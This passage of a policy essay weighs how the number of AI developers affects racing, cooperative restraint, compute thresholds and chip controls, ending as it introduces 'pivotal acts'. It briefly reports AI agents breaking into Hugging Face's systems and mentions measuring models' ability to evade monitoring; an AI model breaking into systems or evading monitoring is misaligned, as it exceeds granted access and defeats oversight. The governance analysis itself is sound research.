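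Gan also describes a case where the number of companies stops mattering. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would move all of them closer to the danger. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Companies actually publish later and less completely, and publishing also helps rivals abroad.

These models agree on the direction, but they are not independent evidence, because they all assume a large reward for being first and a conflict between speed and safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 experiment in which people played a simplified race, found that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. In a larger field more players are behind, which might mean more unsafe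 choices. But those players might instead give up, as players who are far behind do in the model by Stafford and colleagues, and an experiment with a single opponent can't show which would happen.

### When rivals could make developers more careful

Competition can also reward safety. Customers may leave a company whose product harms them, courts may order it to pay damages, and skilled researchers may refuse to work there. Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top" relies partly on these pressures.

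*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how accident costs affect safety investment when one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency that invests in safety has lower costs and can take business from the others. This business only moves from one firm to another, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

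This is a counterexample to the idea that competition always lowers care, but it doesn't carry over easily to frontier developers. Tsoy compares what competing firms do with what would maximize their combined profit, so the result doesn't show that ten firms are safer than five. The company that supplies the model, which most resembles a frontier developer, may invest too little because the firms that use the model keep part of the benefit. Tsoy also covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

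More competition is most likely to make developers more careful if buyers can tell which product is safer, the harm falls mainly on the developer or its customers, and being first is not worth much more than being second. Customers who are unhappy with a monopolist can switch once there is a second or third supplier. For liability to make a company more careful, the company must also be able to pay for the damage. A fine for bad advice can change its behaviour, but a company that causes a catastrophe may owe far more than it owns, or the courts may no longer be functioning to make it pay.

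Recruitment could make companies more or less careful. When there are more employers, a worried researcher can more easily leave a careless company without leaving the field. But a careless company only needs enough capable people who don't mind its carelessness, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

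## Why do agreements get harder to keep as more parties join?

Competitors who are making one another careless could agree to hold back together. If the agreement fails when any one party breaks it, this is a weakest-link problem, and each extra party makes the agreement more fragile. Suppose each party independently has a 95% chance of complying in any given year. The chance that all of them comply for a year is 77% with five parties and 8% with fifty. Agreements also become harder to keep over time, and the chance that five parties all comply for ten years is also only 8%. For a 90% chance that everyone complies for one year, each party must be 97.9% likely to comply if there are five parties, or 99.8% likely if there are fifty.

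Parties respond to the same events, so their choices are probably correlated. If each party had a 95% chance of complying in a given year, and they always complied or cheated together, the chance that all comply would be 95% for any number of parties. Suppose instead that nine years in ten are calm and each party has a 99% chance of complying, but in the tenth year a crisis lowers this to 59%. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all comply is now 86% for five parties, 74% for twenty and 54% for fifty. Correlation can also make full compliance less likely. If a party is more tempted to cheat when it knows that the rest are complying, breaches will be spread over more years. In the worst case, no two parties cheat in the same year, and a group of twenty has a breach every year.

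### Honest disagreement

Parties that all want the best for everyone can still fail to hold back together, because they may disagree about what is dangerous. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. When any party can act alone, the one most optimistic about the action decides what happens to everyone. Developers deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model are in a similar position.

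In their model, an action has a true value *V* for the common good. Each of *n* agents estimates *V* with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is below *x*. If the action is harmful, so that *V* is negative, one agent correctly refrains with probability *F*(−*V*), and all of them refrain with probability *F*(−*V*)ⁿ. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

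1 − *F*(−*V*)ⁿ.

If the errors in the agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value, *V*, is −1, the chance that someone acts is 16% with one agent, 50% with four and 97% with twenty. For a worse action, with *V* at −2, it is 2% with one agent and 37% with twenty. The chance rises even though none of the agents is selfish or biased towards acting.

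The same problem arises in reverse when every party has a veto. If a good agreement (*V* = 1) needs four signatures, there is a 50% chance that at least one party wrongly refuses to sign. Adding parties can therefore make a good agreement harder to start as well as to keep.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is for the agents to share what they know. If four agents average their estimates and act only when the average is above zero, the chance of taking the harmful action with *V* = −1 falls from 50% to 2%, and it falls further with more agents. Without this pooling, larger groups make worse decisions. But pooling takes time, the information may be dangerous to spread, and people often disagree even when they have the same facts.

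Each agent can also discount its own estimate by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it more harshly. In an example where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. Agents can do this without communicating, but each has to know roughly how many others there are, which would be difficult if some AI projects were secret.

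Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for instance by following the law or holding a vote. With five agents and *V* = −1, a majority vote approves the harmful action 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each agent acts alone. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on safety rules. But this works only if everyone accepts the result, and a country determined to go ahead can ignore the vote.

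The main objection is that much progress has come from people who defied the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have worked well in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this point. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse offset some of the excess caution. The second reply makes the curse look more worrying for AI, because commercial rewards already push developers to act first.

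### Keeping a deal through retaliation

Real parties also have interests of their own. If no court will enforce their agreement, they may comply only because they expect the others to retaliate if they break it. Economists have worked this out in most detail for firms that fix prices.

Suppose *n* identical firms charge the same high price and split a profit of Π in each period. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns Π by itself, but from the next period the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything again. Let δ (delta) be the value today of one pound of profit in the next period, so that a patient firm has a δ close to 1. Complying forever is worth Π/(*n*(1 − δ)), and cheating is worth Π. As Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, show, complying is at least as good when

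δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

More firms make the deal harder to sustain because each one's share of the profit shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same.

The requirement is different if firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. A cheat can't take the whole market, but retaliation is also milder, because firms still earn something when they compete. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and we choose units that keep the numbers simple, each firm earns 1/(4*n*) per period by colluding, (*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²) in the period when it cheats, and 1/(*n* + 1)² per period afterwards. Complying is then worthwhile when

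δ ≥ (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

| Firms | Minimum δ, price competition | Minimum δ, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

These requirements are less strict than they look. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year and sees its rivals' prices every month has a monthly δ of about 0.992, which is enough for 126 firms to fix prices under the first formula. In some standard models, larger groups even need less patience. But the formulas only show when cooperation is possible. Competing in every period is also an equilibrium, so each firm has to guess whether the others will cooperate or compete.

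### What happens in the laboratory

In experiments, cooperation without communication usually breaks down by the time there are four firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, had participants act as firms choosing how much to produce. Pairs colluded to some extent, while groups of three produced about as much as selfish firms would in a single round. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced almost as much as firms would under perfect competition. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people and found that collusion falls from two firms to three, and again from three to four.

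More practice does not seem to help larger groups cooperate. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015), groups interacted for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. Three of the six pairs learned to keep their output at the level that maximised their joint profit, but none of the six groups of four did so permanently.

Adding a firm usually changes both the reward for cheating and the number of others each participant has to trust. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated these two changes by adjusting the payoffs so that the incentive to collude was the same for two, three and four firms. The number of firms then had no effect on average output or profit, although it had its usual effect when the payoffs were not adjusted.

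Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held the incentives constant but got a different result. They used a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Each game lasted a minute on average, and players could change their choice at any time. Average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of four or more rarely had everyone cooperating at once, and unlike groups of two and three, they did not cooperate more with practice.

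One explanation is that players are uncertain about what the others will do. If each partner independently cooperates with probability 0.8, all eight partners in a group of nine cooperate only 17% of the time. With the basic payoffs, a player who is sure the others will cooperate needs a δ of only 0.5, whatever the size of the group. If the player thinks each of the others is as likely to defect as to cooperate, the minimum rises to 0.67 in a pair, 0.89 in a group of four and 0.996 in a group of nine.

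Hanaki and Masiliūnas may have missed this effect because their games had a fixed length of 20 rounds, which in theory rules out cooperation through retaliation, and because they tested no more than four firms. Their result still suggests that reducing what a party can gain by cheating might be as useful as limiting the number of parties. But it doesn't show that newcomers are harmless, because a new AI developer would probably change both the incentives and the number of parties to trust.

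Two further results are discouraging for agreements that allow partial restraint. When Martinez-Martinez and Normann let players choose any level of cooperation between none and full, cooperation fell sharply, perhaps because small reductions provoked larger ones. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) reports less cooperation in groups of four, where any two cooperating players were enough, than in pairs, where both had to cooperate, because nobody in the larger groups knew who should make the sacrifice and who could benefit for free.

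### Talking helps

Developers that want to slow down could tell each other their intentions. Fonseca and Normann tested the effect of talking on groups of two to eight participants, who acted as firms setting a price between 0 and 100. The firm with the lowest price got all the customers, so a single firm could break an agreement by undercutting the others. The groups first played without communicating, then with a minute of typed chat before each round.

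| Firms | Average lowest price without chat | Average lowest price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Chat helped groups of every size, and groups of four firms gained the most. Groups of four that chatted first and then had to stop still kept an average price of 67, compared with 6 for those that had not yet talked. But even with chat, larger groups had more trouble keeping prices high. The lowest price was 99 or 100 in about 75% of rounds for pairs and 36% for groups of eight, whose prices also drifted down over time.

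Boczoń and colleagues found an even larger effect in a game where almost nobody cooperated without communication. Free chat before play raised initial cooperation from under 1% to 95%, and cooperation over the whole game with chat was 80%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers changed the game so that players were only just patient enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. So talking can resolve uncertainty about what others intend, but it can't do much when the parties gain little from cooperating.

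Evidence from real cartels is less clear. Fonseca and Normann cite reviews that found no simple relationship between the number of firms and collusion, and many convicted cartels were in industries with a lot of firms. This may be because small groups of firms can often keep prices high without talking, so they have less need to form an illegal cartel that the authorities could catch.

### How AI differs from price-fixing

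Restraint on AI resembles price-fixing in that each developer may want everyone to slow down, but gain even more if only its rivals do. Restraint should be easier to maintain in some ways. A catastrophe would hurt a developer that cheats too, so one that believes in the danger has its own reason to comply. Governments could also make the agreement legal and binding, so that developers could rely on courts instead of retaliation to punish a breach.

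However, a cheating firm has to show its low price to customers, while a developer might hide a training run. The cheat collects the extra profit until the breach is noticed. Under price competition, the minimum of 1 − 1/*n* then applies to the present value of a dollar of profit earned at the end of the hidden period. With a discount rate of 10% a year, two firms can sustain a deal if breaches stay hidden for up to seven years, five firms for up to 28 months, and twenty firms for up to about six months.

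Retaliation is also useless if the first breach gives the cheat a permanent lead or produces a system that causes a catastrophe. Even the chance of an early end to the contest makes parties less patient. If there is a 30% chance each year that the contest ends for any reason, and nothing afterwards counts, the longest tolerable delays in the same example fall to 18 months for two firms, six months for five and six weeks for twenty. These figures come from a model of price-fixing and are not forecasts for AI, but they suggest that a larger agreement needs much faster detection.

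More information about rivals does not always help. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) found in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* that firms competed harder when they could see each rival's actions and profits than when they saw only averages. This may be because they copied whichever rival was earning the most. Inspectors of an AI agreement might avoid this by reporting whether each developer complied without revealing what its models can do.

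### Treaties that enforce themselves

Retaliation can also hurt the parties that carry it out. If one country leaves an environmental treaty, the others could punish it by polluting too, but they would suffer from the extra pollution. Threatening to retaliate works only if the countries would want to follow through. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) argues that this limits how many countries can sustain full cooperation, because after a breach the rest can agree to carry on without punishing anyone.

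In the simplest version of Barrett's model, a country that cooperates pays a cost *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit *d*. The cost is larger than *d*, so no country would cooperate alone. Full cooperation among *N* countries can enforce itself only if

*N* ≤ 1 + *c*/*d*.

For example, suppose there are five countries, and each one that cooperates gives up 4 but provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. If all five cooperate, each gains 11. If one leaves, it gains 12, and the other four keep cooperating because they still gain 8 each. Countries keep leaving until only two cooperate. Neither will leave, because the other would then stop too. The two cooperating countries gain 2 each and the three free riders gain 6 each, for a total of 22 instead of 55.

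If the cost is 149 and the benefit is 1, the limit is 150 countries. But when all 150 cooperate, each gains only 1 after subtracting its cost of 149. In this model, a treaty can have many members only when they gain little compared with their costs. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already concluded from two earlier models that when many countries share a resource, such treaties improve little on countries acting separately.

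Real environmental agreements have 25 countries on average, according to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, far more than the two or three members in many of these examples. A large treaty may ask for little more than its members would have done anyway, so this average doesn't refute Barrett. A more serious concern, which Karp and Simon (2012) raise in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, is that economists based their consensus about small coalitions on examples with particular formulas. Barrett also assumes that countries are identical, which real ones are not.

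Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett explains that a ban was so cheap relative to its benefits that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country joined. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which punished them without damaging the ozone layer. A treaty on AI could use a similar penalty if its members controlled something that outsiders needed.

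Barrett's limit may not apply if a single breach would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. The remaining parties would then gain nothing by holding back, so their threat to quit the agreement would be believable however many there were. But the threat deters only a party that would rather comply than see everyone race. A party that thinks the danger is exaggerated might prefer the race, and a larger group is more likely to include such a party.

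## Does control of computing power depend on there being few developers?

Laws and agreements about AI are easier to enforce if the authorities control something that every developer needs. The best candidate is compute, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are cheap to copy and nearly impossible to take back. Compute comes from physical chips, which have four useful properties:

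- Large training runs are easy to detect, because they take thousands of specialised chips, usually in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it.
- Officials can measure how much compute a developer has and check what it reports.
- A few companies dominate several steps in making the chips, so governments would have to intervene in only a few places.

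These properties could help governments in three ways. Governments could find out who is training what, for instance by requiring reports of large training runs. They could steer access to compute, so that beneficial projects get more and reckless ones get less. And they could enforce rules, for example with hardware that runs a risky training job only if several parties approve. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

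The list of properties does not include a small number of developers. Compute governance relies on two kinds of scarcity that are easy to confuse. Few firms make advanced chips, and few developers train large models. If a hundred developers trained large models on chips from a single manufacturer, a government could still trace the chips and stop deliveries to a developer that broke the rules, but it would need enough staff to supervise a hundred companies. If dozens of factories around the world made the chips and only five developers trained large models, supervising the five would be easy, but nobody could stop a sixth developer from buying the chips it needed.

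Neither kind of scarcity helps much unless dangerous models need a lot of compute. Recent evidence has weakened this assumption the most.

### Where the law draws the line

The European Commission can also designate a model below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to, according to National Law Review. The strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's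 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's legislature nearly said outright that it was assuming few dangerous developers. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that smaller developers, or ones behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. The law therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), from a law firm, warns that the review may be necessary because cheaper computing and more investment could bring many more developers within the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gives the opposite reason, warning that more efficient training could let riskier models stay outside it.

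### How many models will cross the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in three steps.

1. It projects the size of each year's largest training run from spending on hardware, the compute that a dollar buys and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. It spreads the year's other models below the largest one, following the pattern of releases from 2010 to 2024. It then adjusts this pattern for how many models it expects within a factor of ten of the largest.
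3. It draws a sample of models from that distribution and counts how many are above the line.

The median forecast is 10 models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch also ran a conservative and an aggressive scenario, which differ in how much developers invest and how many compete.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
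|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes that only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level, but 61 models still exceed the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore create a lot of work for regulators even if there are few frontier developers.

These figures probably leave some models out. Epoch counted only notable models, such as highly cited or record-breaking ones, and treated all versions built on one original training run as a single model. This matters more as a compute threshold falls further behind the frontier. When it made the forecast, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

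Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 with more than 10²⁵. Their forecast depends partly on the share of all training compute that goes into the largest model, and that share would presumably fall if more developers competed at the top. Epoch's median forecast roughly doubles every year from 2027 to 2030, which implies about 120 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2029. That is within Kumar and Manning's range, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both forecasts extrapolate from much the same history.

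### Frontier models below the line

Both forecasts also depend on outsiders' estimates of how much compute companies used, some of which were found in December 2026 to be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), discusses what companies should measure if they want to slow down. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, citing that post, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

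*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. This could hold even if the developer put no limit on the speed of its research. A developer that stayed at the frontier this way would never meet California's definition of a frontier developer.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. These numbers are guesses, but the argument is sound. A threshold's usefulness depends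 on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and those capabilities could stay above the line even if most Claude models are below it.

At the sixfold annual fall in required compute discussed earlier, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would soon take less than even the European threshold. Budgets also keep growing, so more models cross the threshold whether or not they can do anything new. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

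Computing thresholds have missed models since at least 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, DeepSeek's latest models that year fell below California's computing threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Exceeding the computing threshold doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

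Anthropic has wanted lawmakers to lower the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that this is about 100 times below the level of the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an earlier post, from October, in which Sacks warned that a bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

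Both sides have a point. Kumar and Manning's ranges suggest that the lower threshold would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028. It would offset only about 15 months of efficiency gains, after which lawmakers would need to lower it again.

### Other ways to draw the line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. Developers would tell officials about models above a threshold, and tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need. Regulators would also update the threshold as the technology changed and combine it with other measures. Having many models above the threshold would be less of a problem under this approach, since most could pass through quickly. The filter would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody would test them.

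Another option, which Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, is to regulate companies by how much they spend. A Michigan bill would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for this approach. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data. A spending test would cover a company that spent billions of dollars on these without a single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But it would miss a small group that cheaply modified an open-weight model, so this approach still assumes that dangerous developers are rich.

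Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the frontier, for instance at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The workload stays manageable because the rule stops covering amounts of compute that it once covered. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall outside the rule in about 18 months, even though it would be at least as capable as today's largest model. The rule therefore offers little protection against capabilities that earlier models already had.

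The most direct solution is to regulate models by capability. Kaplan wants companies to track general test scores, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to AI research. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and more developers mean more models to test.

California may try to hold every AI company to baseline standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for these mandatory standards, with independent testing during training and after release. The state is also speeding up two laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Combining these measures is sensible because covering every company will take many more auditors.

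### Who makes the chips

Laws about training runs depend on developers reporting the runs or officials finding out some other way. Controls on chips apply before a developer has the hardware, and they rely on bottlenecks in the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

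Chip design is becoming less concentrated. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the processors that Google uses, in the third quarter of 2026. Their total computing capacity equaled that of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's shipments. However, TSMC also manufactures TPUs, so a second large designer doesn't remove the manufacturing bottleneck.

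The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands has not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines there. These controls require a few supplier countries to cooperate, but they don't depend on there being few developers. They may work better against a country with many developers. If ten Chinese companies split a fixed supply of chips equally, each has a tenth of what a single national project could use. This advantage would disappear if the government told the companies to pool their chips.

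Export controls seem to have limited the size of Chinese data centres. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

The comparison is less reassuring for supporters of export controls than it appears, because the record for computing capacity at a single site is rising quickly. It has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, a site with 7% of the current record matches the record from about 27 months earlier, roughly when Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s.

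An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, so a site with 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. If Horinger is of similar size, it has enough hardware to train a model with as much compute as was used for most of the 2026 Claude models. It does not have enough to also run as many experiments and serve as many users as Anthropic does at the same time, and the controls may have the most effect here.

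Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls encourage smuggling, evasion and decoupling, in which a country builds its own supply chain. Huawei's chips are a step towards decoupling. If China eventually makes as many good chips as it needs, American controls will stop working there, even if there are few developers.

### Tracking chips and training runs

Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry of AI chips. It would identify each chip and record who owned it and when it changed hands. The registry would have to track every shipment, so its workload would depend on the number of chips and owners, and only indirectly on the number of developers training large models.

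The registry would have to be very accurate. Under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so losing track of one chip in 700 would be enough for a secret run of that size. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only one in 7,000. Smugglers would also have to bring the missing chips together and keep them running, which is harder than hiding them one at a time.

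A location check could help find missing chips. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a signature that no other chip can produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location. The check would show which country a chip is in, but not who is using it or what for, and it would only work on chips that can communicate with the server.

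Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are another source of information. They know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so they can calculate an upper limit on training without looking at the customer's data. For example, 10,000 H100s running at full speed for 100 days perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider could rule out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, but not one above 10²⁵. It also could not tell from the total whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring that would reveal this kind of information while protecting the customer's privacy.

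Cloud reporting is easiest when there are few cloud companies, as there are now. It would not cover developers who own their data centres, so they would have to report for themselves. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, included duties for compute providers, but SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. Neither of these two laws therefore uses cloud companies to check what developers report.

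### Ways around the controls

Developers can avoid attention by splitting a training run between many sites. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them in one large data centre, because long-distance communication is slow. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before combining its results with the others'. If these methods work well enough at large scale, a developer could spread 29,000 chips over thirty buildings, which would be much harder to spot than one. The developer would still need to obtain at least as many chips in total.

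Training with less compute is a more serious problem because it weakens nearly every measure. Better algorithms reduce the compute a general-purpose model needs, and some specialised models never need much. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models with dangerous capabilities as a limit of compute governance, and say that small-scale uses of compute will probably need other policies.

People who download a finished model do no training at all, and often need only a consumer graphics card to run it.

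| Measure | What the measure needs to be scarce | Effect of splitting a run between sites | Effect of training with less compute | Effect of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Developers above the line | Undeclared runs are harder to find | The model falls below the line | Users are not covered |
| Export controls | Chip makers and supplier countries | Little, since the run needs as many chips | Fewer chips are enough | Controls limit only how many copies can run |
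| Registry and location checks | Chip makers | Chips are still traceable | Smaller gaps in the records are enough | Consumer hardware is outside the system |
| Cloud reporting | Cloud companies | Each company may see only part of the run | The run is too small to report | Small users look like any other customers |

Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds and tracking consumer hardware too, but Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing to limit the threat to privacy. Compute controls with that exemption are not meant to stop someone from running a small model at home.

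Control of computing power can still reduce the scale of misuse. Someone with one graphics card might run a single hacking agent, but an attack that uses 100,000 agents requires a data centre. So chip controls are more useful against dangers that grow with the amount of compute than against those where one copy of a model is enough to cause the harm.

### How much delay the controls can provide

Supporters of compute governance, including Pilz and colleagues, mostly claim that it gains time. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among its limits. CNAS, an American think tank, estimates that the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in five years.

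This makes it possible to estimate the delay. Suppose controls multiply a follower's costs by *k*, its budget stays the same, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of *g* every year. The follower then arrives later by

log *k* / log *g* years.

If costs fall fourfold a year, which is CNAS's figure, doubling the follower's costs delays it by 6 months, a tenfold increase by 20 months and a hundredfold increase by 40. If they fall about 8.5-fold a year, the faster estimate given earlier, the delays are 4, 13 and 26 months. Very strict controls therefore delay the follower only a few times as long as moderate ones. The delays would be shorter if the follower's budget grew.

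Delays may also be shorter because followers have other sources of help. If China's only disadvantage were that Horinger has 7% of the leading site's capacity, and the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, China would be about 18 months behind. The measured lag has averaged only seven months. Distillation, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad could explain some of the gap, though the largest single site is also a crude measure of the computing power a country's developers can use. But the delays that Moonshot expects from the new American rules suggest that tighter controls could still slow followers.

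Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Both are physical inputs that governments can track, but a nuclear bomb still takes about as much enriched uranium as it did ten years ago, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Officials who control compute, unlike nuclear inspectors, therefore have to track smaller and smaller amounts to prevent the same capability from spreading.

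A delay of a year or so could still be very valuable if people use it to prepare, but otherwise the same harm happens later. Software companies, for example, could use the leading models to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers have models as good, and governments could improve their defences against pathogens.

The number of developers also affects how long the delay lasts. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, the delay ends when the first follower arrives. Suppose controls delay each follower by 15 months on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and the delays are independent and normally distributed. The first of five followers would arrive after about 10 months on average, and the first of twenty after 7 or 8. So even controls that affect every developer equally provide less time as the number of followers grows.

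## Can one project act first and stop everyone else?

Chip controls only delay the arrival of a careless developer. A more drastic idea is for the first project with powerful AI to use it to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, did much to develop this idea, although he and MIRI now recommend a different approach. Stopping everyone else is a best-shot problem with a deadline, because the first project has to succeed before a careless second project has powerful AI too.

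### What counts as a pivotal act

A pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now, according to LessWrong's entry on the term, which was first published on the reference site Arbital. Since late 2021, researchers have used the term for actions that secure a win or make one much more likely.

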